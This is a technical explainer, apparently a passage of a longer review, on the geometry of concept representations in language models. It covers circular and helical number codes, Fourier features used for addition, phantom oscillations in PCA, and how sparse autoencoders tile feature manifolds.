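$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2.$$

Each shape's score is its stress, the mismatch between the two sets of distances on activations not used in the fit. The shape with the lowest stress is selected. The candidates were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle and a set of equally distant clusters.

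In all five instruction-tuned models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, a circle fitted calendar dates best, and a semicircle fitted the dates of twentieth-century events best. Durations and frequencies such as "every day" fitted a logarithmic line, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and a few months. The researchers say this may be because they spaced the durations and frequencies logarithmically in their dataset. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map.

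The stress scores of different shapes were often close, and it took 500 rounds of resampling to establish a clear winner. Resampling shows that a ranking is stable, but the winner may still be only slightly better than the runner-up. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid representations of a concept at once. A single high-dimensional representation can also produce near-ties. If each month had its own perpendicular direction, some matrix $W$ would map the months to a perfect circle, another to a perfect line and a third to any grouping into clusters. Low stress for a circle therefore shows that some projection of the activations forms a circle, but the full manifold may have many more dimensions.

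Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the models use these subspaces. They added noise to the date's activation in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy fell when the noise was in the two dimensions their method had found, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the two dimensions carry information about the date, but weaker evidence that the dates form a circle, because noise would also lower accuracy if the dates were arranged differently in the same plane.

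### Why the coordinates are waves

Suppose $n$ values are evenly spaced around a circle at the angles $\theta_j = 2\pi j/n$, and the inner product of the averages for two values depends only on the number of steps between the values. We can write it as $G_{jk} = s_{j-k}$, with subscripts taken modulo $n$ and $s_r = s_{-r}$ because direction doesn't matter. The matrix $G$ is then circulant, which means that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

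The eigenvectors of $G$ determine the PCA coordinates, and for a circulant matrix we can find them by hand. We multiply $G$ by a cosine that goes around $m$ times and write $k = j - r$:

$$\sum_k G_{jk}\cos m\theta_k = \sum_r s_r \cos(m\theta_j - m\theta_r) = \cos m\theta_j \sum_r s_r\cos m\theta_r + \sin m\theta_j \sum_r s_r \sin m\theta_r.$$

The last sum is zero, because the terms for $r$ and $-r$ cancel. What remains is the original cosine times a constant,

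$$\lambda_m = \sum_r s_r \cos m\theta_r,$$

so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_m$. The same calculation works for the sine and gives the same eigenvalue. Each frequency therefore contributes a pair of coordinates,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_m}{n}}\,\big(\cos m\theta,\ \sin m\theta\big).$$

When $n$ is even, the fastest wave has only a cosine, so twelve months have five pairs and one single coordinate. Because the two eigenvalues in a pair are equal, PCA may return any rotation of the pair.

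If similarity falls smoothly with separation, the slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of many values whose similarity falls exponentially with separation. If similarity falls slowly relative to the size of the circle, the variance in the $m$th pair is nearly proportional to $1/m^2$. The first pair then holds about 61% of the variance, and the first two pairs hold about 76%. A plot of the first two components shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only in plots that include later components.

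### Five dimensions and ringing

A network may need to tell many values apart, which calls for high similarity between each value and itself and almost none between different values. With few dimensions this isn't possible for every pair. Suppose the network keeps the constant and the first two harmonics, all with equal weight. Each value then has the five coordinates

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big),$$

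and the similarity of two values separated by the angle $d$ is

$$s(d) = \frac{1 + 2\cos d + 2\cos 2d}{5}.$$

| Separation | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

As the angle between two values grows, their similarity falls to zero, turns negative and rises again, so values on opposite sides of the circle are more alike than values 108° apart. This pattern is called ringing, and Gurnee and colleagues also saw it in their character-count curve. It comes from cutting off the higher frequencies, which can also cause faint ripples near sharp edges in compressed images. Five values spaced 72° apart would show no ringing, because their vectors would all be perpendicular. Ringing appears when the network has to fit more values into the same dimensions.

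How sharply the frequencies are cut off also matters. If the weights taper off, the similarity becomes $(1 + \tfrac43\cos d + \tfrac23\cos2d)/3$, which is never negative. However, values 72° apart then have a similarity of 0.29 instead of 0, so near neighbours are harder to tell apart. A network that needs to separate neighbours may therefore do better with ringing.

Centring makes ringing look stronger than it is. Removing the constant coordinate from the five-dimensional example lowers the cosine at 108° from −0.25 to −0.56 and at 72° from 0 to −0.25. Centred vectors sum to zero, so some of their cosines must be negative. Anyone who reports ringing should therefore compare similarities before and after subtracting the mean.

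### Where the symmetry comes from

The derivation assumes that similarity depends only on separation. Karkada and colleagues trace this symmetry to the text that models learn from. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give every word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ is how common word $i$ is, the vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of

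$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance predicts. In Wikipedia text, the entries for pairs of months depend mostly on how many months apart they are, and fall roughly exponentially with that distance. The block for the months is therefore nearly circulant, and the theory predicts a closed loop with waves of whole-number frequencies. For years, which do not wrap around, it predicts an open curve. The predictions matched word embeddings that the researchers trained on Wikipedia, and agreed well with the internal representations of language models. The rate of decline was a free parameter, but that single number had to account for the sizes of many waves.

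The circle doesn't depend on months occurring near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed all the month–month entries from a matrix for 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month's position can be recovered from the words it occurs with. In their model, the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

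This theory applies to models with one vector per word, but a language model can change a word's representation according to its context, such as whether "May" is a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular through the layers of a language model. The theory uses co-occurrence to explain why a loop should be there at the start, but it does not describe how later layers can improve it.

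A linear probe can recover a year or a location from a few components because the components are waves, and a straight line is a sum of waves of increasing frequency. Each additional component therefore sharpens the estimate. For evenly spaced values that wrap around, such as month numbers, which jump from 12 to 1, Karkada and colleagues prove that the relative squared error falls at least as fast as about $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of components. In practice, more components can also make a probe worse. When they trained a probe to predict the year, its error on years held out of training peaked when the number of components equalled the number of training years, because the probe could then fit its training data exactly, including the noise.

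### A shift becomes a rotation

The rotation that moved every month forward on the flat circle has a counterpart for each pair of waves. A shift by the angle $\delta$ rotates the $m$th pair by $m\delta$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos m(\theta+\delta)\\ \sin m(\theta+\delta)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos m\delta & -\sin m\delta\\ \sin m\delta & \cos m\delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta\\ \sin m\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

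To move forward by three months, we rotate the first pair by 90°, the second by 180° and the third by 270°. Doing this for every pair moves the whole curve, including its ripples, along itself. A single matrix can apply all these rotations.

The same idea works for numbers if the coordinates include circles with several periods. Adding 7 turns a circle of period 10 by 252° and a circle of period 100 by 25.2°. On a wave of period 2, which separates odd from even, adding 7 reverses the sign. Adding two numbers that both vary is harder, because the angle of rotation then depends on the input. It requires products such as

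$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b,$$

which no fixed matrix can produce from separate waves for $a$ and $b$.

### Numbers as a helix

Language models seem to use waves for addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of new problems correctly. They measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, while others raised the scores of numbers near 108. Across the test problems, the strongest high-frequency waves in these score changes had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

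Fast and slow waves complement each other. A slow wave can favour numbers near 108, but its peak is too broad to single out one number. A wave of period 2 can rule out 107 and 109 but favours 108 and 8 equally. Zhou and colleagues found the slow waves mainly in the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and the fast ones mainly in those of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch showed no fast waves and was less accurate. When the researchers gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model, it reached perfect test accuracy.

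Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied models that had no extra training in arithmetic. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The researchers focused on GPT-J, and in its activations for single numbers they found Fourier components with periods 2, 5 and 10, and a first principal component that increased almost linearly from 0 to 99. When they included numbers up to 360, this principal component had a sharp break at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

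They combined the line and the waves in a generalised helix,

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^\top,$$

where $h_a$ is the activation for the number $a$ and $C$ is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression, after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. They included the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because we count in tens. The formula has nine functions, although for whole numbers the sine with period 2 is always zero.

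To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with one from another. They gave the model a problem such as $a' + b$, replaced the activation for $a'$ with the helix's approximation of the activation for $a$, and measured how much this raised the logit of $a+b$, the score the model gives that answer before converting scores to probabilities. For comparison, they inserted the actual activation for $a$, its first nine principal components and a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives the increase in the logit of $a+b$ at the best layer.

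| Task | Actual activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the actual activation and PCA recovered 73%. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and addition evidently doesn't depend on all of them. But PCA did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations contain something useful that the nine functions miss. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition and possibly other structure for other tasks.

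They also describe how GPT-J adds, using a method they call the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In patching tests at some layers, nine functions of $a+b$ described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. The most important neurons also responded periodically, most often with the same periods as the helix.

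The most important step, combining the two helices, is also the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do this with trigonometric identities like the one above, but could not isolate that computation. The helix for $a+b$ was also less important in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, so that model may use other methods alongside the Clock algorithm.

### Ends, uneven spacing and missing labels

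Years and temperatures do not wrap around, so values at either end have neighbours on only one side, and the similarity matrix is not circulant. Under the exponential model of Karkada and colleagues, the components are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers and no longer come in equal pairs. For example, if similarity falls by a factor of $e$ over half the interval, solving their equations gives a first component that completes about 0.65 of a cycle across the interval and a second that completes about 1.05. Plotted against each other, they form an open arch, much like the semicircle that Tiblias and colleagues found for historical events.

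Without equal pairs, a shift along the concept is no longer a simple rotation in each plane, and the last value has no next value to shift to. The number helix avoids part of this problem by combining a straight line with circles of short period, but it still describes only the fitted range.

Uneven spacing also breaks the pattern, though a change of scale sometimes restores it, as the logarithm did for the years in GPT-2. Places on a map are harder to rescale. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed the components numerically. The leading components still varied slowly across the map, although they were not exact waves, and models' representations had similar patterns. PCA remains usable for such concepts, but the formulas for a circle do not apply.

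A more basic obstacle is that labels may be missing. Averaging by value requires them, and supervised multidimensional scaling also requires a distance between values. Goodfire used an unsupervised method to find a curve for how well words rhyme with "-ore", a label few people would have thought to try. Even when a concept has a label, it may be the wrong one, like the plain year for GPT-2, or incomplete, as the multiplication results suggest for numbers.

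### Phantom oscillations

PCA can produce oscillations from data that contain none. Neuroscientists know this problem from recordings of brain activity, and Shinn analysed it in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording's commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), explains that signals that are merely smooth, or shifted copies of one another, give oscillating components. They warn that any result from such methods is compatible with "a large family of potential realities".

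*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) has a simple example. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bump $z(t)$, scaled by its own strength $a_i$, but that neuron $i$ responds slightly early or late, by $\tau_i$. For small shifts, its response is approximately

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

PCA finds one component that looks like the bump and another that looks like its slope, which rises and then falls below zero. The next components add more wiggles, even though there is only one signal and it does not oscillate.

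In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random vector, shifted each by a random amount, and found that their principal components were sine and cosine waves. The derivation for the months explains why. Random shifts make the covariance of two positions depend only on their separation, so the covariance matrix is circulant, whatever the original vector looks like.

The objection applies to feature manifolds. If a network represents nearby values similarly and treats all parts of the range alike, PCA will produce wave-shaped components, even if the network computes with local detectors or with nothing periodic. Loops and arches in a plot of the first few components are therefore weak evidence for a Fourier code. A better control is artificial data with the same smoothness but no further structure. Shuffling the labels is inadequate because it destroys the smoothness along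 with the waves.

Some of the evidence is harder to dismiss this way. Smoothness favours slow waves, so it cannot explain a strong wave of period 2, in which each number differs sharply from its neighbours. The fast waves in number representations must come from something else, such as our use of decimal digits. Karkada and colleagues also predicted the waves' frequencies and sizes from text statistics, not just their presence. Their derivation explains where the geometry comes from, but leaves open whether a model computes with it.

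Only an intervention can settle that question, and it has to match the claim. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from GPT-J, its addition got worse by about as much as when they removed the number's whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such causal role. These results show that the model uses information in that subspace and that the order of the numbers matters, but not that the model treats each frequency as a separate part, because the same subspace has many other bases.

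Testing whether different frequencies play different roles requires editing some and leaving the others alone. Zhou and colleagues filtered low or high frequencies out of the layers' outputs in GPT-2-XL. The model could add correctly without the low frequencies from attention layers or without the high frequencies from MLP layers, but it needed some of each. This is direct evidence that attention and MLP layers divide the work by frequency, though only in one fine-tuned model and for one task.

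## How sparse dictionaries divide a manifold into local features

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike averaging by value, but it usually divides a curve into local features instead of returning smooth coordinates. Simple geometry explains much of this behaviour, though dictionaries trained on language models fit this explanation less neatly. Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries find more concepts or mostly split the same ones into smaller pieces.

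### A circle of features in a toy model

Networks may divide a manifold into separate units themselves, before anyone trains a dictionary on them, as the curve detectors in the vision network suggest. Chris Olah and Josh Batson looked for this effect in a toy model, which they described in Anthropic's notes of May 2023. They started from the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compress a list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. Instead of independent features, they used a large number of features at equal angles around a circle. Each data point has a random angle $\theta$ and a magnitude $m$, and the feature at angle $\phi$ has the value

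$$x_\phi = \begin{cases} m\cos\left(\dfrac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\right) & \text{if } |\phi-\theta| \le \pi\ell/2,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how finely the network has to distinguish positions. Each feature responds to half of the circle when $\ell = 1$ and to a 36° arc when $\ell = 0.2$, so ten of the smaller arcs fit side by side around the circle.

As they varied $\ell$, Olah and Batson saw what they call "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuous circle with separate units. They suggest that this may be what researchers mean by features. But they describe the results as extremely preliminary, and they had seen hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was an optimization failure, meaning that training had missed a better solution.

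A dictionary that returns ten features for an angle might be copying ten units in the network, or it might be dividing a smooth curve into ten parts. The features could look the same either way, so it helps to work out what a dictionary would do with a perfectly smooth circle.

### The arithmetic of tiling

Suppose a dictionary has $n$ atoms at equal angles around a circle of radius one, and only one atom may be active at a time. The best choice is the nearest atom. If it lies at an angle $\delta$ from the point, the best coefficient is $\cos\delta$, and the squared error is

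$$1 - \cos^2\delta = \sin^2\delta.$$

The squared error is largest halfway between two adjacent atoms, where $\delta = \pi/n$ and the error is $\sin^2(\pi/n)$. This is 0.146 for 8 atoms, 0.038 for 16 and 0.0024 for 64. Doubling the number of atoms cuts this maximum error to about a quarter.

Manifolds with more intrinsic dimensions need many more atoms. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension $d$, halving the distance between neighbouring atoms cuts the error to a quarter but takes about $2^d$ times as many atoms. That is twice as many on a curve and 64 times as many on a six-dimensional manifold.

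On the circle, allowing a second active atom eliminates the reconstruction error. Four atoms at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° reconstruct every point exactly, because every point lies between two neighbouring atoms and the absolute values of its coordinates are the coefficients. A fifth atom can't improve the reconstruction, but it can lower the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, the penalty for the point at 45° is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with these four atoms and only 1 if there is also an atom at 45°. When the two nearest of $n$ atoms are active, the average penalty around the circle is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$, which falls towards 1 as $n$ grows.

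| Atoms | Active at once | Worst squared error | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.0024 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 1.27 |

In the last row, each atom's coefficient is a quarter of the cosine of its angle to the point, or zero if the cosine is negative. This code is also exact, and its coefficients have the same average sum as those of the four-atom code. An SAE's penalty on the sum therefore favors neither code, although the second has four times as many atoms active at once.

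In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that trained SAEs tile the circle. They used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. As the number of atoms rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle into smaller stretches and their total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after the circle had dozens of atoms. The encoder can compute the four-atom code exactly, but not the 8- or 24-atom codes in which two atoms are active. Those codes need a coefficient that peaks sharply at the atom, while a ReLU applied to a weighted sum gives a rounded peak. Finer tiling therefore lowers the penalty but loses some accuracy.

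### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold $\mathcal{M}$. In capture, a small fixed set of atoms $S^*$ reconstructs every point $x_m$ on the manifold to within a precision $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x_m)\,D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x_m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $z_i(x_m)$ is the coefficient that the encoder gives to atom $D_i$. The set may have no more atoms than the manifold has embedding dimensions. The set of atoms stays the same along the manifold while the coefficients change.

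The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms. In shattering, different stretches of the manifold have nearly disjoint sets of active atoms, like the 64 atoms that activate one after another around the circle. The number of atoms then depends on the manifold's size, not its embedding dimension. In dilution, many atoms are active at each point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. The 16-atom code is a simple example. According to Bhalla and colleagues, a diluted manifold often involves about ten times as many atoms as it has embedding dimensions.

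They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible, based on older results in sparse coding. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension $k$ and the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span exactly this subspace. Suppose also that the reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$ and that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1},$$

where the coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary. An idealised encoder then captures the manifold with an error at most proportional to $\lambda$. For a circle, the limit on $\mu$ is 1/3, so all atoms must be at least about 71° apart. For a manifold that spans six dimensions, the limit is 1/11.

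These are strong assumptions. The theorem takes the spanning atoms as given and does not show that training would find them. It also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time and recomputes the coefficients after each pick. Unlike an SAE, this procedure allows negative coefficients. To reconstruct a circle, a non-negative code without a bias needs at least three atoms in the plane. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which is over the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover the simplest dictionary with which an SAE could reconstruct a circle.

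### A benchmark with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark to see which of the three outcomes training produces. It contains 48 manifolds, six variants of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled all the manifolds to the same average size and placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each observation is the sum of one point from each of a few randomly chosen manifolds (four in the test data), plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients, with 512 atoms and with $k$ ranging from 3 to 25.

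Their main measure is restricted $R^2$, the share of a manifold's variance that the SAE can reconstruct with only $n$ of its atoms. To compute it for one manifold, they take these steps:

1. Encode all test observations in which the manifold is active.
2. Pick the atom whose direction explains the most variance in the manifold's true contribution, remove that part, and repeat until there are $n$ atoms.
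3. Set all other coefficients to zero and decode.
4. Compare the result with the manifold's true contribution.

A value near 1 when $n$ equals the embedding dimension indicates capture. The encoder encodes the whole mixture, so the test shows whether it selects the right atoms when other manifolds are present.

Restricted $R^2$ was highest near $k = 4$. With smaller $k$, the SAEs shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups of atoms, and larger $k$ caused dilution, with many redundant atoms active at each point. Even at $k = 4$, four active atoms usually cannot reconstruct four manifolds exactly. The eight manifold types have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so four manifolds together usually span about ten dimensions.

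The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model is likely to be. The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, so they could fit into 128 dimensions without superposition. They overlap only because their subspaces are random.

Restricted $R^2$ can also underestimate a good code. For the exact four-atom code of the circle with $n = 2$, the procedure picks two perpendicular atoms, but each is active on only half of the circle, so the score is 0.5. The directions of these two atoms already explain all the variance, so the procedure has no basis for picking the two opposite atoms next. A non-negative code that uses two atoms per dimension can therefore look more spread out than it is. Selecting atoms by how much their actual coefficients improve the reconstruction would be fairer.

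Bhalla and colleagues also counted the atoms active on at least a tenth of a manifold's points, and measured how far apart each atom's points were. The one-tenth cutoff makes extreme shattering hard to detect, because a manifold split into more than ten equal, separate tiles would have a count of zero.

### Dilution in Llama-3.1-8B

The same researchers then examined the dictionaries they had trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which include five types of SAE. The standard type penalizes the sum of coefficients, JumpReLU sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK works as in the benchmark. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more atoms than others. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only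 the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The explained variance increased with the number of atoms and levelled off only when that number was well above the manifolds' embedding dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. This result is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so some SAEs may still capture some manifolds. The measure's bias against non-negative codes may also account for part of the gap.

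The activity of individual atoms is more direct evidence. For days of the week, the researchers sampled points in the space of the first three principal components, encoded each point and coloured it by its most active atom. They found atoms selective for each day, so the SAEs used more than the three or four atoms that a flat circle requires. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same research, gives an example for temperature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. As with the features on the rhyme curve, neither label shows that the atoms belong to one scale.

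Years show a more complicated pattern. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most important atoms of each SAE as a function of the year. In most SAEs, some atoms carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit. The digit atoms are not local in time, since each is active once every ten years. With this code, twenty atoms for decades and ten for digits could identify 200 years, which would need 200 atoms if each year had its own tile. Identifying a year requires an active atom from each family, so no single atom corresponds to a year.

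The arrangement of the years on a helix may explain the digit atoms. If one turn takes ten years, a single ReLU atom can separate the same few final digits on every turn by making a flat cut parallel to the helix's axis.

### How the encoder shapes the tiles

An atom's receptive field is the set of activations for which the atom is active, and its possible shapes depend on the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these shapes for common SAEs. A ReLU or JumpReLU atom is active wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The atom can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. In a TopK SAE, an atom's weighted sum also has to be among the $k$ largest, which gives its receptive field the shape of one or more wedges. Wedges suit concepts that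 differ in angle, but TopK also fixes the number of active atoms for every input.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limitations on clusters of artificial points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin and others closer to it. A flat boundary could separate the far clusters but not the near ones. They measured how well the best atoms matched one cluster of each kind using the F1 score, which is 1 if an atom is active on all the cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on the separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on the other. TopK SAEs had similar, fairly low average scores on both clusters, although their best atom matched the separable one well.

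The second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions and mostly avoided this problem. A fixed $k$ causes a similar problem when the number of manifolds varies between activations. It provides too few atoms for activations with many manifolds and too many for those with few, and the extra atoms can produce dilution, as in the benchmark.

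Bhalla and colleagues' plots of real activations for days of the week show the same differences. TopK SAEs divided the space around the days by angle, while standard SAEs used flat boundaries. The shapes of these regions therefore depend partly on the SAE and are weak evidence of how the model itself divides the week.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both limitations. Its encoder measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and gives the nearest ones positive coefficients, which always add up to 1. The number of active points can vary. SpaDE had an F1 score of 1 on both clusters in the first experiment. It also produced the most selective atoms on activations from an image model, where the concepts were ten image classes.

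However, Hindupur and colleagues mostly studied concepts that exclude each other, such as image classes. Bhalla and colleagues point out a problem when concepts combine. If an activation is the sum of a point for the temperature and a point for the day, it lies close to neither manifold, so SpaDE's points have to represent combinations such as "warm Tuesday". With eight tiles for each concept, an additive dictionary needs 16 atoms, whereas a dictionary of points needs 64. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points generally lie away from the separate manifolds. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with about 85% or more for most of the other SAEs. SpaDE remains useful where each activation contains only one concept.

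### Finer tiles or new features?

A larger dictionary could use its extra atoms for rare concepts or for finer tiles on common manifolds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model this as a choice about how to divide $N$ atoms among features. Feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations and receives $n_i$ atoms, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. If each atom serves only one feature and different features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the SAE minimises

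$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

They then assume that frequencies and losses both follow power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

A large $\alpha$ means that most features are much rarer than the most common ones. A large $\beta$ means that additional atoms on the same manifold soon stop being useful.

At the best allocation, moving an atom from one feature to another brings no gain, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ has the same value for every feature. It follows that

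$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one atom grows in proportion to $N$, so a larger dictionary keeps finding new features at a steady rate. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the atoms however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features found, $D(N)$, then grows more slowly:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

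With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many atoms finds only five times as many features. Even a single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the researchers could not establish either. To estimate $\alpha$, they took two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and ranked each SAE's atoms by how often they are active. The frequencies fell with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which the researchers interpret as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured exponents would make $\alpha$ negative. Taken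 literally, this would suggest that larger dictionaries do keep finding new features. The measurements are weak evidence either way, because tiling also changes how often atoms are active.

The estimates of $\beta$ depend on the manifold's shape. When the researchers trained SAEs on hollow spheres, the loss for the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 atoms, and $\beta$ was only about 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8. They then let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature varied in intensity. With this change, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each sign. The researchers consider this the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice.

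Thresholds probably explain the change. A ReLU atom needs a threshold above zero to cover a narrow stretch, and its tile then depends on intensity, as the July unit's did. With a threshold of zero, an atom covers half of the circle at any intensity, which is what the four-atom code requires. A TopK encoder without a bias avoids this dependence on intensity, because scaling an activation doesn't change which coefficients are largest. The experiments used only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so the reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

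Fine tiling should also produce pairs of atoms that point in nearly the same direction. SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had few such pairs. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE the researchers examined, those neighbours were never active across 250 million tokens. In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of atoms did have very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates rather than separate tiles. This test detects only very fine tiling. On a circle, neighbouring atoms need a cosine of 0.97 to count as close, which requires at least 26 evenly spaced atoms, while ten evenly spaced atoms have a cosine of 0.81.

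Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Larger dictionaries reduced the error much faster at some layers than at others. About five-sixths of the way through the networks, the error fell roughly as the number of atoms to the power −0.15, so doubling the number of atoms reduced it by only about a tenth. Estimates of the activations' curvature and intrinsic dimension predicted each layer's rate of decline better than depth alone, even for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

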